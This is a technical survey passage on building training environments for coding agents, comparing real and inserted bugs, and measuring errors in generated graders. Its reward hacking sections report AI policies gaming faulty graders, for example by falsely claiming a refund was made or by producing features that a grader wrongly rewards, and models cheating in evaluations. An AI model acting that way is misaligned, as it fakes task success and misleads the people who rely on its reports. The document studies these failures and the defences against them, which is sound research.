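*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) tested installation on its own with 54 repositories, 21 from scientific research and 33 from popular open-source projects. Separate agents read the repository, plan the installation, write a Dockerfile and summarize any errors, while ordinary scripts run the builds. The system revises the Dockerfile until it works or the system gives up. Across four language models, EnvAgent built 43.5 of the 54 environments on average, compared with 23.5 for Codex and Claude Code, the general coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, using the same models.

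"Built" means that Docker could follow the instructions and that the resulting container ran without critical errors. The project's own tests don't have to pass. A separate measure uses 2,108 hand-written checks, e.g. whether a tool has the right version or a test command runs. Cheng and colleagues multiply the share of environments built by the weighted share of checks that the built ones satisfy. With Claude Opus 4, EnvAgent scored 74.0 and built 90.7% of the environments, so the built ones satisfied

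74.0 / 0.907 ≈ 82%

of the checks. For Claude Code with the same model, the figure is 30.1 / 0.463 ≈ 65%. An environment can therefore count as built and still lack something the project needs. In a training task, this could make a correct solution fail.

The comparison with Claude Code is uneven. Running Claude Opus 4, Claude Code stopped after an average of 84 seconds and cost $0.58 per repository, while EnvAgent took 43 minutes and cost $10.50. The shared prompt included an instruction to write a Dockerfile but none to build it and fix the errors. The result shows that repeated building and repair helps a lot, but not that the work needs several specialized agents. A better test would have Claude Code keep going until the build succeeds. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better with or without EnvAgent.

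Developers of large models use such pipelines in production. The pipeline for GLM-5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced over 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. StepFun, another Chinese developer, reports a 40% success rate in building environments for its model Step 3.5 Flash, and treats environment building as a skill to train. The skill suits this kind of training because an agent can install a project from a terminal, and the project's own tests can grade the result.

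### How much of the task is real

Pipelines differ in how much they take from real projects. When a task uses a real bug fix, people have already written the bug report, the fix and the tests, so an agent only has to install the software. When a task uses an inserted bug, people wrote the working program and its tests, and a model or script breaks the program. In a fully generated task, a model writes the program, the solution and the tests.

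The shop's bug could have arisen in any of these ways. A developer might have made the mistake and repaired it later. A model might have changed `>` to `>=` in working code, making `test_same_day` fail, and another model could have written the user's report. Or a model might have written the whole shop. If that model wrongly treated orders delivered on the promised date as late, its solution would use `>=` and its test would require it. The tests would fail before the "repair" and pass after it, so the check would not reveal the mistake.

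**Real repairs.** Collections of tasks based on real repairs often contain generated parts. In Scale-SWE, an agent writes the fail-to-pass tests if the developer wrote none. It is told not to write tests that directly call a function introduced by the repair, since these would fail on the old code just because the function is missing. Gemini 3 Pro writes the problem statement. If the pull request has no useful description, the model is told to "hallucinate the likely error message" from the code changes. It is also asked for an example that triggers the bug, but isn't required to run it. Four PhD students nevertheless judged 94 of 100 randomly chosen tasks valid. If the sample is representative, about 6,000 of the 100,000 tasks are faulty.

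Most pull requests do not become tasks. Zhao and colleagues started with 6 million, had a language model select 1 million, and ended up with 100,000 tasks, or 10% of those selected. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar yield of 8% for the collection OpenSWE, which has 45,320 tasks from 572,114 pull requests. Some of the tasks that passed were still unusable. In one, the issue specified a check of a version's full identifier, but the test was written for only its first seven characters. In others, the issue included the exact edit.

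OpenSWE cost $891,000 to build, or about $20 per environment. Fu and colleagues then spent $576,000 to have the model GLM-4.7 attempt each task four times, and kept the tasks it solved once or twice. This left about 9,000 environments at $163 each for building and filtering combined, not far below the $200 that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave as the lowest price of a human-written task. However, the money also paid for 13,000 transcripts of successful solutions. *MEnvAgent* (2026) extends the approach to ten programming languages, with 3,005 tasks from 942 repositories.

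Yang and colleagues used five methods to insert bugs into code repositories, creating SWE-smith's 50,137 tasks. The tasks cost $1,360 in total, or less than 3 cents each, although this paid for issue text for only 10,000 of them. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains that the cost is low because one installation can serve many tasks.

| Method | How it creates a bug | Attempts that break a test | Cost per attempt |
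|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | A model receives a function and deliberately breaks it | 56.0% | 0.38 cents |
| LM Rewrite | A model sees only a function's header and description, and tries to write it again | 35.0% | 3.93 cents |
| Procedural | A script changes the code, e.g. removes a condition | 40.2% | 0 |
| PR Mirror | A model undoes an old pull request in the current code | 33.8% | 5.53 cents |
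| Combine | A script puts several bugs from the same file or module together | 96.9% | 0 |

A model may learn little from a bug, even one that breaks a test. *SWE-Hub* (2026) gives the example of a flipped comparison, much like the bug in the shop. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists other common problems, such as overly broad changes and code only weakly connected to the tests.

*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) tries to get more natural bugs by collecting ones that agents introduce by accident. In its FeatAdd method, an agent must add a new feature without breaking the existing program. If it accidentally breaks a test, the result becomes a task. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41.4% of these tasks, compared with 65.9% of those from SWE-smith. The mix of bug types also resembled that in human-written code. However, the bugs were less realistic in size than SWE-smith's. They changed 4.2 files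 on average, compared with 1.2 for both SWE-smith's changes and the fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

*SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write bugs. The training data came from 13,407 real repairs in 688 repositories, and the model learned to turn the repaired code back into the faulty version. In a variant called SWE-at-Scale+, the model describes the change in words, and another model, which is not told that the change is a bug, edits the code. Within five attempts, SWE-at-Scale+ produced a usable task from 94.0% of the starting points, compared with 72.2% for the best version of LM Rewrite.

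Software engineers compared bugs from SWE-at-Scale+ with real ones and judged the generated bug more likely to occur in practice 61.2% of the time. This shows that the generated bugs look plausible, but not that they are more realistic, since the real bugs did occur. Four coding models solved 17 to 37% of SWE-at-Scale+ tasks, compared with 70 to 97% of SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower solve rates to greater difficulty, but vague problem descriptions could also lower them. They evaluate the tasks for realism, usability and difficulty, none of which directly measures how much a model learns from the tasks.

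**Fully generated tasks.** *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) trains 7-billion-parameter models on transcripts from generated environments. Training on 280 transcripts of general programming work improved three of four measures. Training on 213 transcripts of bug fixing did slightly better on SWE-bench Verified, and combining all the transcripts did much better than either. The combined set was also larger, so its advantage may come from the amount of training as well as the variety.

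The instruction in a generated terminal task could be "compress last week's log files and delete the originals", with a container full of logs as the starting state and no program to repair. The generator also has to write a solution and a script that inspects the files at the end. The fail-to-pass rule still applies, so the script should fail in the untouched container and pass after the solution has run. The equivalent of a pass-to-pass test would check that this week's logs are still there.

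### Do real bugs teach more than inserted ones?

We cannot answer this question from the scores published with each dataset. SWE-Gym's 2024 score is mainly of historical interest, and the later results come from different learners and very different numbers of transcripts.

| Dataset | Source of the bugs | Tasks | Repositories | Learner | Transcripts | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
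| SWE-Gym | Real issues | 2,438 | 11 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 491 | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym | Real code changes, undone | 4,600 | 10 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 3,300 | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith, by Yang and colleagues | Mostly inserted | 50,137 | 128 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5,016 | 40.2% |
| Scale-SWE, by Zhao and colleagues | Real pull requests | 100,000 | 5,200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 71,498 | 64.0% |
| OpenSWE, by Fu and colleagues | Real pull requests | 45,320 | 12,800 | Qwen2.5-32B | 13,000 | 62.4% |

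Researchers use the word "synthetic" in different ways. R2E-Gym undoes changes that people made to a program and has a language model write the problem statements. Sonwane et al. count the resulting bugs as human-authored, while Zhao et al. and Fu et al. list the dataset as synthetic.

BugPilot contains the closest like-for-like test. Sonwane and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B on 5,621 transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4 solving tasks from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. They then trained separate copies of the resulting model further, each on about 1,200 more transcripts from a single source, and averaged each copy's score over three runs on SWE-bench Verified.

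| Additional transcripts | Source of the bugs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.87% |
| R2E-Gym | Changes made by people, undone | 50.73% |
| SWE-smith | Inserted by scripts and models | 50.53% |
| BugInstruct | Inserted by an agent told to create a bug | 49.87% |
| FeatAdd | Accidents while an agent adds a feature | 51.93% |

R2E-Gym and SWE-smith differ by 0.20 points, or one problem out of 500. FeatAdd leads R2E-Gym by six problems. With only three runs each, even this gap may well be due to chance. When Sonwane and colleagues repeated the FeatAdd training with the smaller Qwen3-14B, its score fell slightly, from 41.13% to 40.40%.

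The test matches the number of transcripts and the model that produced them, but not the cost of creating the tasks, which a later section covers. Every copy had already trained on thousands of transcripts on both human-authored and inserted bugs. A model without that earlier training might benefit more from one kind of bug than the other.

Yang and colleagues ran a smaller test without this earlier training. They took 1,000 tasks from each of four methods, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt them, and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 507 successful transcripts per method. Three methods scored too close together to rank: PR Mirror, which recreates bugs that people once fixed (9.2% ± 1.7), LM Rewrite (8.8% ± 1.7) and procedural changes (8.6% ± 1.8). LM Modify scored 5.7% (± 1.5). In both studies, training on bugs that models wrote deliberately, as in LM Modify and BugInstruct, gave the weakest results.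 How a model produces a bug may therefore matter more than whether the bug once existed in a real project.

The problem statements don't seem to need a human author either. When Yang and colleagues trained on PR Mirror tasks, the scores were 7.8% with the original issue text (319 transcripts) and 7.7% with text from a language model (328 transcripts).

Zhao and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on transcripts that DeepSeek-V3.2 generated in the same way for three datasets. The model's score rose from 22.0% to 54.8% with SWE-Gym, 54.6% with SWE-smith and 64.0% with Scale-SWE. They infer that real data is inherently more effective than synthetic data, even when there is much more synthetic data.

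Zhao and colleagues used the same procedure for all three datasets, but different amounts of data. They made five attempts per task, so SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks could have produced at most 12,190 transcripts, while Scale-SWE produced 71,498. Scale-SWE's lead of more than nine points could therefore come from having at least 5.8 times as many transcripts as SWE-Gym, or from its much larger range of repositories. SWE-Gym's bugs are also real, but it did no better than SWE-smith.

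Training on two different collections of real repairs can also produce a larger gap in scores than training on real versus inserted bugs did in the matched tests. Fu and colleagues found that a 32B model scored 50.2% after training on SWE-rebench, an earlier collection, and 62.4% after training on OpenSWE with the same agent software. With a 72B model, the gap shrank to 2.6 points. OpenSWE has more than twice as many tasks, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of task quality from that of quantity either.

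All of these comparisons use supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's transcripts. Sonwane and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with GRPO. Starting from the 32B model that scored 49.87%, they trained for 25 steps, with 64 FeatAdd bugs per step and eight rollouts per bug, or 12,800 rollouts in total. The score rose to 52.40%, 0.47 points above the result of fine-tuning on the same kind of bugs. The run used 64 GPUs for 50 hours, or 3,200 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning took 80 GPU-hours, excluding the generation of Claude's transcripts. They report no matching reinforcement learning run on R2E-Gym or SWE-smith, so the experiment can't show whether real or inserted bugs work better for reinforcement learning.

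## Generated graders and their errors

Unlike most code repositories, a generated environment such as a simulated shop or mailbox has no existing tests, so the model that writes the task must also write the grader. Training will then reinforce whatever that grader accepts.

### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | Task in the shop | What it checks | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a computed answer | "When did order 1043 arrive?" | Whether the reply matches the date that a program read from the database | Rejects "5 March" because the stored answer is 2025-03-05 |
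| Generated test code | "Write a function that lists late orders" | Whether the function returns the right orders on test data | Accepts a function that fails on cases missing from the tests |
| Final database state | "Refund the late order" | Whether the refunds table holds the full price of order 1042 and nothing else | Rejects a refund paid in two parts that add up to the full price |
| Model judge with a generated rubric | "Apologise for the delay" | Whether the reply meets each item on a list, e.g. gives the promised and the actual date | Accepts a reply that gives only one of the dates |

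Answer comparison tends to reject correct answers, while model judges tend to accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports both kinds of error for 500 answers to mathematics problems. A rule-based comparison rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. The rule-based comparison rejected 0.028672 when the reference answer was 448/15625, which is the same number. The model judge accepted a solution that had changed the problem and left the answer box empty.

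Rule-based graders often reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that 38.5% of the about 226,000 answers that a rule had rejected in *TinyV* (2025) were correct. *TinyV* traces most wrongful rejections by rules to differences in language, format and notation.

### Agent-World's reward rule

*Agent-World* gives a reward of 1 or 0, with no partial credit. For its programmatic tasks, the reward is 1 if the attempt passes the generated checking script. For its graph tasks, which come from a walk over connected tools, a language model judges the attempt y at task x against m criteria:

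reward = 1 if (1/m) · Σⱼ Judge(x, y, rⱼ) = 1, otherwise 0

Judge returns 1 if the attempt meets criterion rⱼ and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is 1 only if the attempt passes every criterion. Small judging errors therefore add up. If a rubric has ten criteria and the judge is right about each one 98% of the time, independently, a perfect attempt passes with probability

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

With twenty criteria, this falls to 67%. If a GRPO group had eight perfect attempts at the ten-criterion task, there would be about an 80% chance that the grader failed at least one. The update would then make that attempt less likely, although it was as good as the others.

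In return, the strict rule passes few bad attempts. An attempt that misses one criterion passes only if the judge gets that criterion wrong and the other nine right, which happens 1.7% of the time. If the reward were the average over the criteria, this attempt would get about 0.88 and a perfect one 0.98, so training would only weakly favor fixing the missing item.

Real errors are not independent. If a criterion is ambiguous, the judge may mark every attempt in the group as failed for the same reason, which leaves the group with no training signal.

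### How errors change what training rewards

Let p be the share of attempts that truly succeed, f the false-positive rate (the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts) and n the false-negative rate (the share of correct attempts that it rejects). Correct attempts that get a reward make up p(1 − n) of the total, and wrong ones make up (1 − p)f, so

share of attempts rewarded = p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f

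For p = 0.05, f = 0.05 and n = 0.1, the share of attempts rewarded is 0.045 + 0.0475 = 9.25%, and just over half of the rewarded attempts are wrong. The table holds f and n fixed and varies the difficulty.

| True success rate | Correct and rewarded | Wrong and rewarded | Wrong share of rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 18% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 4.75% | 51% |
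| 2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 73% |
| 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Hard tasks do worse because they produce more wrong attempts that the grader can mistakenly accept, and fewer correct ones to outnumber those mistakes. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2 or 3% of the time. With this grader, an impossible task would appear to have a 5% pass rate and so would meet that threshold. About a third of its GRPO groups of eight would contain at least one accepted attempt. If a group contained exactly one, that attempt would get the large advantage that rare successes receive, +2.65.

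Even so, a policy can learn from a grader like this if its errors are random. Any particular wrong attempt gets a reward only 5% of the time, while a correct one gets it 90% of the time. The difference between the two is

J = (1 − n) − f = 1 − f − n

or 0.85 in this example. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors scale the learning signal by J, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes it further. In theory, learning slows down as J falls towards 0 and goes in the wrong direction if J is negative.

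Some experiments in their survey fit this theory. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on 40% of the training questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so J alone doesn't determine the result. The kind of error also matters. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad and colleagues trained a model to write code with J fixed at 0.3. It scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

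### Reward hacking

An error that the policy can learn to cause is more serious, because the error rate during training can rise far above the rate measured beforehand. Suppose that 5% of attempts correctly refund order 1042, and another 4.75% only tell the customer that the refund is done. The judge always accepts this false claim and rejects all other wrong attempts. The average false-positive rate is still 5%, because 4.75 is 5% of the 95 wrong attempts in every hundred. But the false claim always earns 1, while the real refund earns 0.9 on average, so training favours the claim. If the claim grows to half of all attempts and real refunds grow to a quarter, the false-positive rate rises to 50/75, or 67%, without any change to the grader.

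In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi cover, Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in the grader for simple arithmetic tasks. When the grader accepted any answer with a certain irrelevant feature, the policy learned to produce the feature and ended with a success rate of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. With a different feature, success stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit an error that gave a reward only half the time, which makes sense because solving the task gave more reward.

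A model can also learn reward hacking from the transcripts it imitates. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on transcripts of which 1.2% contained hacking. Two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true success rates collapsed. Removing the hacked transcripts prevented this, but doing so requires a trustworthy measure of success. A pipeline that uses the same faulty grader to select transcripts would keep the hacked ones. Agent-World, EnvScaler and many of the coding projects in the previous section also begin by fine-tuning on a stronger model's transcripts.

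Hacking also makes evaluation results hard to interpret. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

### How accurate are graders written by models?

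*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing graders for 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks. For each task, a model received the instruction and the environment, but no solution, and wrote a program that passes or fails an attempt. The study then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden attempts, including several valid solutions per task, ordinary mistakes and deliberate efforts to fool the grader.

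| Model that wrote the graders | Valid attempts accepted | Invalid attempts rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 0.54 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 0.14 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 0.11 |

All 19 models wrote graders that were better at rejecting invalid attempts than at accepting valid ones. On average, graders that compare tool calls accepted 79.2% of valid attempts, graders for code accepted 40.2%, and graders that check interactions or the final state of an environment accepted 27.7%. The last group includes the kind of check that a shop or booking system needs.

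Most of the wrongful rejections came from graders that rejected every attempt at a task. In one customer-service task about a credit card, the model listed the tools that a valid attempt may use but omitted a harmless one that looks up past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that tool, so the grader rejected them. Another grader identified office products by keyword and rejected all nine valid solutions to its task because its keywords didn't cover headphones. The models did test their graders, but often only on solutions that fitted their assumptions, and some never got a correct solution to pass.

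Running a real solution before writing the grader can prevent this. For one task about exchanging a product, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the exchange, recorded the final state of the database and wrote a grader that accepted all nine valid solutions. In another set-up, it tried to replay an exchange that it had never completed, and its grader accepted none of the nine solutions. Agent-World's programmatic tasks also start from a working solution, which the generator sees when it writes the checking script, so its scripts may be more accurate than the graders in VerifierBench.

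A grader that fails every attempt is also easy to find. Agent-World drops tasks with such graders when it checks that an agent can solve each task. Graders that pass invalid attempts are harder to remove this way. In separate runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the graders failed every attempt. If the same was true of the graders in the table, all the false positives came from the other two thirds. The false-positive rate, at most 5.4% overall, would then be up to about 8% among the graders that remain after such a check.

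Song and colleagues offer indirect evidence that EnvScaler's checking functions work by showing that stronger models consistently pass its tasks more often. This evidence is weak because the share of rewarded attempts in the formula above rises with p whenever J is positive, so even quite an inaccurate grader will usually rank a strong model above a weak one.

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li et al., 2026) combines several kinds of grader. Scripts check the agent's reply, any files and the server's log of tool calls, and a model judges the quality of the reply. The false refund claim would earn no credit, because the log shows that no refund took place. Any forbidden action sets the whole score to zero. The model's judgment can contribute at most 55% of the score. This limit is meant to ensure that fixed rules decide most of the score, but at the limit they decide only 45%.

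### Training on rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a judge's errors affect the model being trained. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the judge marked as met. Three newer models from different companies served as a reference panel.

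| Judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly accepted | Criteria wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These are shares of all criteria. The false-negative rate counts only criteria that an answer meets, so it must be at least as high as the figure in the last column. If errors were independent, the strong judge would pass a perfect medical answer with ten criteria at most 0.968¹⁰ ≈ 72% of the time under Agent-World's all-or-nothing rule. Agent-World's rubrics mostly cover specific facts, such as a restaurant's rating of 4.6, which are probably easier to judge than medical advice.

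Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the judge's newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the learner with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the learner with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

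The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or covered a related topic instead of the right one. In about a third of the 53,447 cases, a criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. Splitting such criteria in two might help, but the team did not test this.

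A better judge cannot fix a bad rubric. Gupta and Joshi note that even after a model was trained with the strong judge, other models that compared answers without seeing the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of its gains in rubric score came on criteria that reward mentioning something, many of which a model can satisfy by writing more.

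Access to reference answers when writing a rubric can also affect how well the trained model performs. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues found that a model scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without them.

### Errors in human-built graders

Graders written by people also contain many errors. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. The tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered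 functionality beyond the description. For example, one developer had fixed three issues together, and the tests check all three although the description mentions only one.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because they were hard, so 59.4% is not an estimate of the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark. About 82 of the 138 are flawed, which is at least 16% of all 500 problems. In the BugPilot experiment, the best and second-best sources of bugs differed by six problems, far fewer than the number of flawed ones.

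Looking at failures also mostly reveals tests that are too strict. Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for tests that are too lenient. On 28.5% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench Verified, an automated search found a repair known to be wrong that still passed the tests. For the training tasks in R2E-Gym, the figure was at least 25.0%. Gupta and Joshi report that when a language model wrote new tests to close these gaps, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct repair.

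OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter that flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Investigator agents then reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), while a separate group of engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The engineers named tests that check too little as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in only 4.1%, so the agents may miss lenient graders more often.

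The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, they must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memorised solutions may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories, which had already led the analysis firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark.

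Yin and colleagues found similar faults while preparing VerifierBench. They excluded 45 of their 267 original tasks because the benchmarks' own graders had errors. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of which were excluded because the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

A lenient test does not always harm the model being trained, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a model with the original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems. These tests accept 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejects. Their leniency raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2 points, and the model did not learn to exploit it over 800 training steps.

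### Defences that researchers have tested

Most defences work against only one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no training studies on graders for agents that use tools over many steps, so almost all the evidence comes from mathematics and short programs. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

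**Wrongful rejections.** *TinyV* adds a small model that rechecks only the answers a rule has rejected. This raised the learner's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The small model may also accept wrong answers, but the survey found no figure for how often it does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* instead has a small model check about a tenth of the rejections, uses them to estimate the rate of wrongful rejections (n), and corrects the update for it. This raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 with artificial errors that depended on the answer's format, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders.

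**Lenient graders.** Rajan's audit repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60, using a loop that runs new tests in a container. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Thaman made graders for tool-using agents harder to exploit, which cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering the success rate. Thaman's study was an evaluation, so it doesn't show whether agents would find new exploits during training.

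*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) retrained a model judge on worthless answers that it had accepted. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge disappeared. But a new search still found worthless answers that the retrained judges accepted between 9 and 31% of the time.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes how a rubric's criteria are combined into a score. It groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it, so a learner cannot offset a missing essential with easy points elsewhere. Agent-World's rule is the extreme case, in which the entire rubric is one group. Smaller groups should cause fewer wrongful failures, because the judge has to be right about fewer criteria at once.

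The training reward keeps rising after reward hacking begins, so it can't show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure the probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. The smaller the gap between the probabilities with and without the rubric, the more the model has absorbed the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. Stopping there would have avoided most of the decline in the panel's scores.

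**Occasional use of a trusted grader.** Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with a correct one at regular intervals. Doing this every ten steps turned a permanent stall into a delay. Preventing a collapse required doing it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty grader rewarded.

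## Checking generated environments and filtering tasks

Replacing a faulty grader during training requires having a correct one. Most pipelines instead try to discard faulty environments and tasks before training starts. Their checks cover whether the program runs, whether a player can reach the goal, whether the score reflects skill, and whether repeated attempts lead to the same answer.

### Does it run?

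AutoEnv has three verification stages after its self-repair loop. First, a simple agent plays each environment briefly, and the pipeline drops any environment that crashes or hangs. Next, the pipeline generates 15 levels and drops the environment if the validator accepts none of them. The third stage compares the scores of two models. Zhang and colleagues put 100 themes through this process, all written by a language model, and had a person review 25 of them first. They report percentages, from which these counts follow:

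| Stage | Unreviewed themes | Reviewed themes | All themes | Yield of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75 | 25 | 100 | – |
| Runs without crashing | 66 | 24 | 90 | 90.0% |
| Produces a valid level | 64 | 23 | 87 | 96.7% |
| Passes the two-model test | 45 | 20 | 65 | 74.7% |

The overall yield is the product of the three:

0.900 × 0.967 × 0.747 ≈ 65%

Crashes account for only 10 of the 35 failures, and the two-model test for 22. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that 94 of 1,200 generated machine-learning tasks failed the execution checks, even with several attempts at each. A sanity check on the scores removed another 194, leaving 912. Checking only for crashes would have kept most of the tasks that these two systems rejected.

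For EnvScaler, Song and colleagues started with 266 environments and dropped the 75 that passed too few of their test calls. The most common faults were type and attribute errors, such as code that reads an attribute an object doesn't have. The second most common was inconsistent state, which in the shop could mean a refund that appears in the refunds table but not in the customer's balance.

*Agent-World* is less strict about individual tools and keeps any that pass more than half of their tests. Suppose `get_shipment` crashes on every order that hasn't shipped yet, and four of its ten tests involve such orders. The tool passes the other six tests, so *Agent-World* keeps it, and a learner that calls it on an unshipped order gets an error.

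The low threshold makes sense because the tests may also be wrong, and a stricter rule would drop good tools with bad tests. But one agent writes both the tools and the tests, so the same misunderstanding can affect both. If the agent overlooks that a refund shouldn't exceed the price of the order, it probably won't build this limit into `issue_refund` or test for it.

### Can a player reach the goal?

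A program that runs can still contain impossible tasks. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 websites generated by a language model and found an average of 12.4 defects per site. The most common defects were faulty content, such as placeholder text, and structural faults, such as broken links. Missing controls and missing steps were rarer but the most likely to make a task impossible, as in a shop with no button for placing the order.

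Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible at first. The system then repaired each site, and was designed to continue until no critical defect remained and every task had a sequence of actions that completed it. The repairs raised the feasible share to 94.8%. The team also reports that the method produced stronger policies with PPO and improved transfer to existing benchmarks such as WebArena.

Other pipelines use weaker checks. AutoEnv requires only one of 15 levels to be valid, and the same coding agents write both the level generator and the validator that judges the levels. In ClawEnvKit, Li and colleagues use a single model call to look for impossible requests, such as one for tomorrow's emails. If a task fails this or another check, the pipeline retries up to three times before dropping it. They report that all 104 finished tasks in a sample are valid, but they measured this with their own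 structural validator, and the pipeline discards tasks that fail validation.

*ProgAgent* (2026) has a separate agent write and run its own solver for every task, then compare the tools, the data and the grader with the instruction. A working solver is better evidence that a task is solvable than a model's opinion. When the agent finds a fault, the pipeline repairs the task and checks it again instead of discarding it.

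### Does the score reflect skill?

AutoEnv's third stage runs the same kind of agent with two models, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1. If the weaker model consistently gets more reward, the pipeline drops the environment. This catches rewards that favor worse behavior. If the shop subtracted a point for every correct refund, the weaker model would probably score higher because it would make fewer correct refunds.

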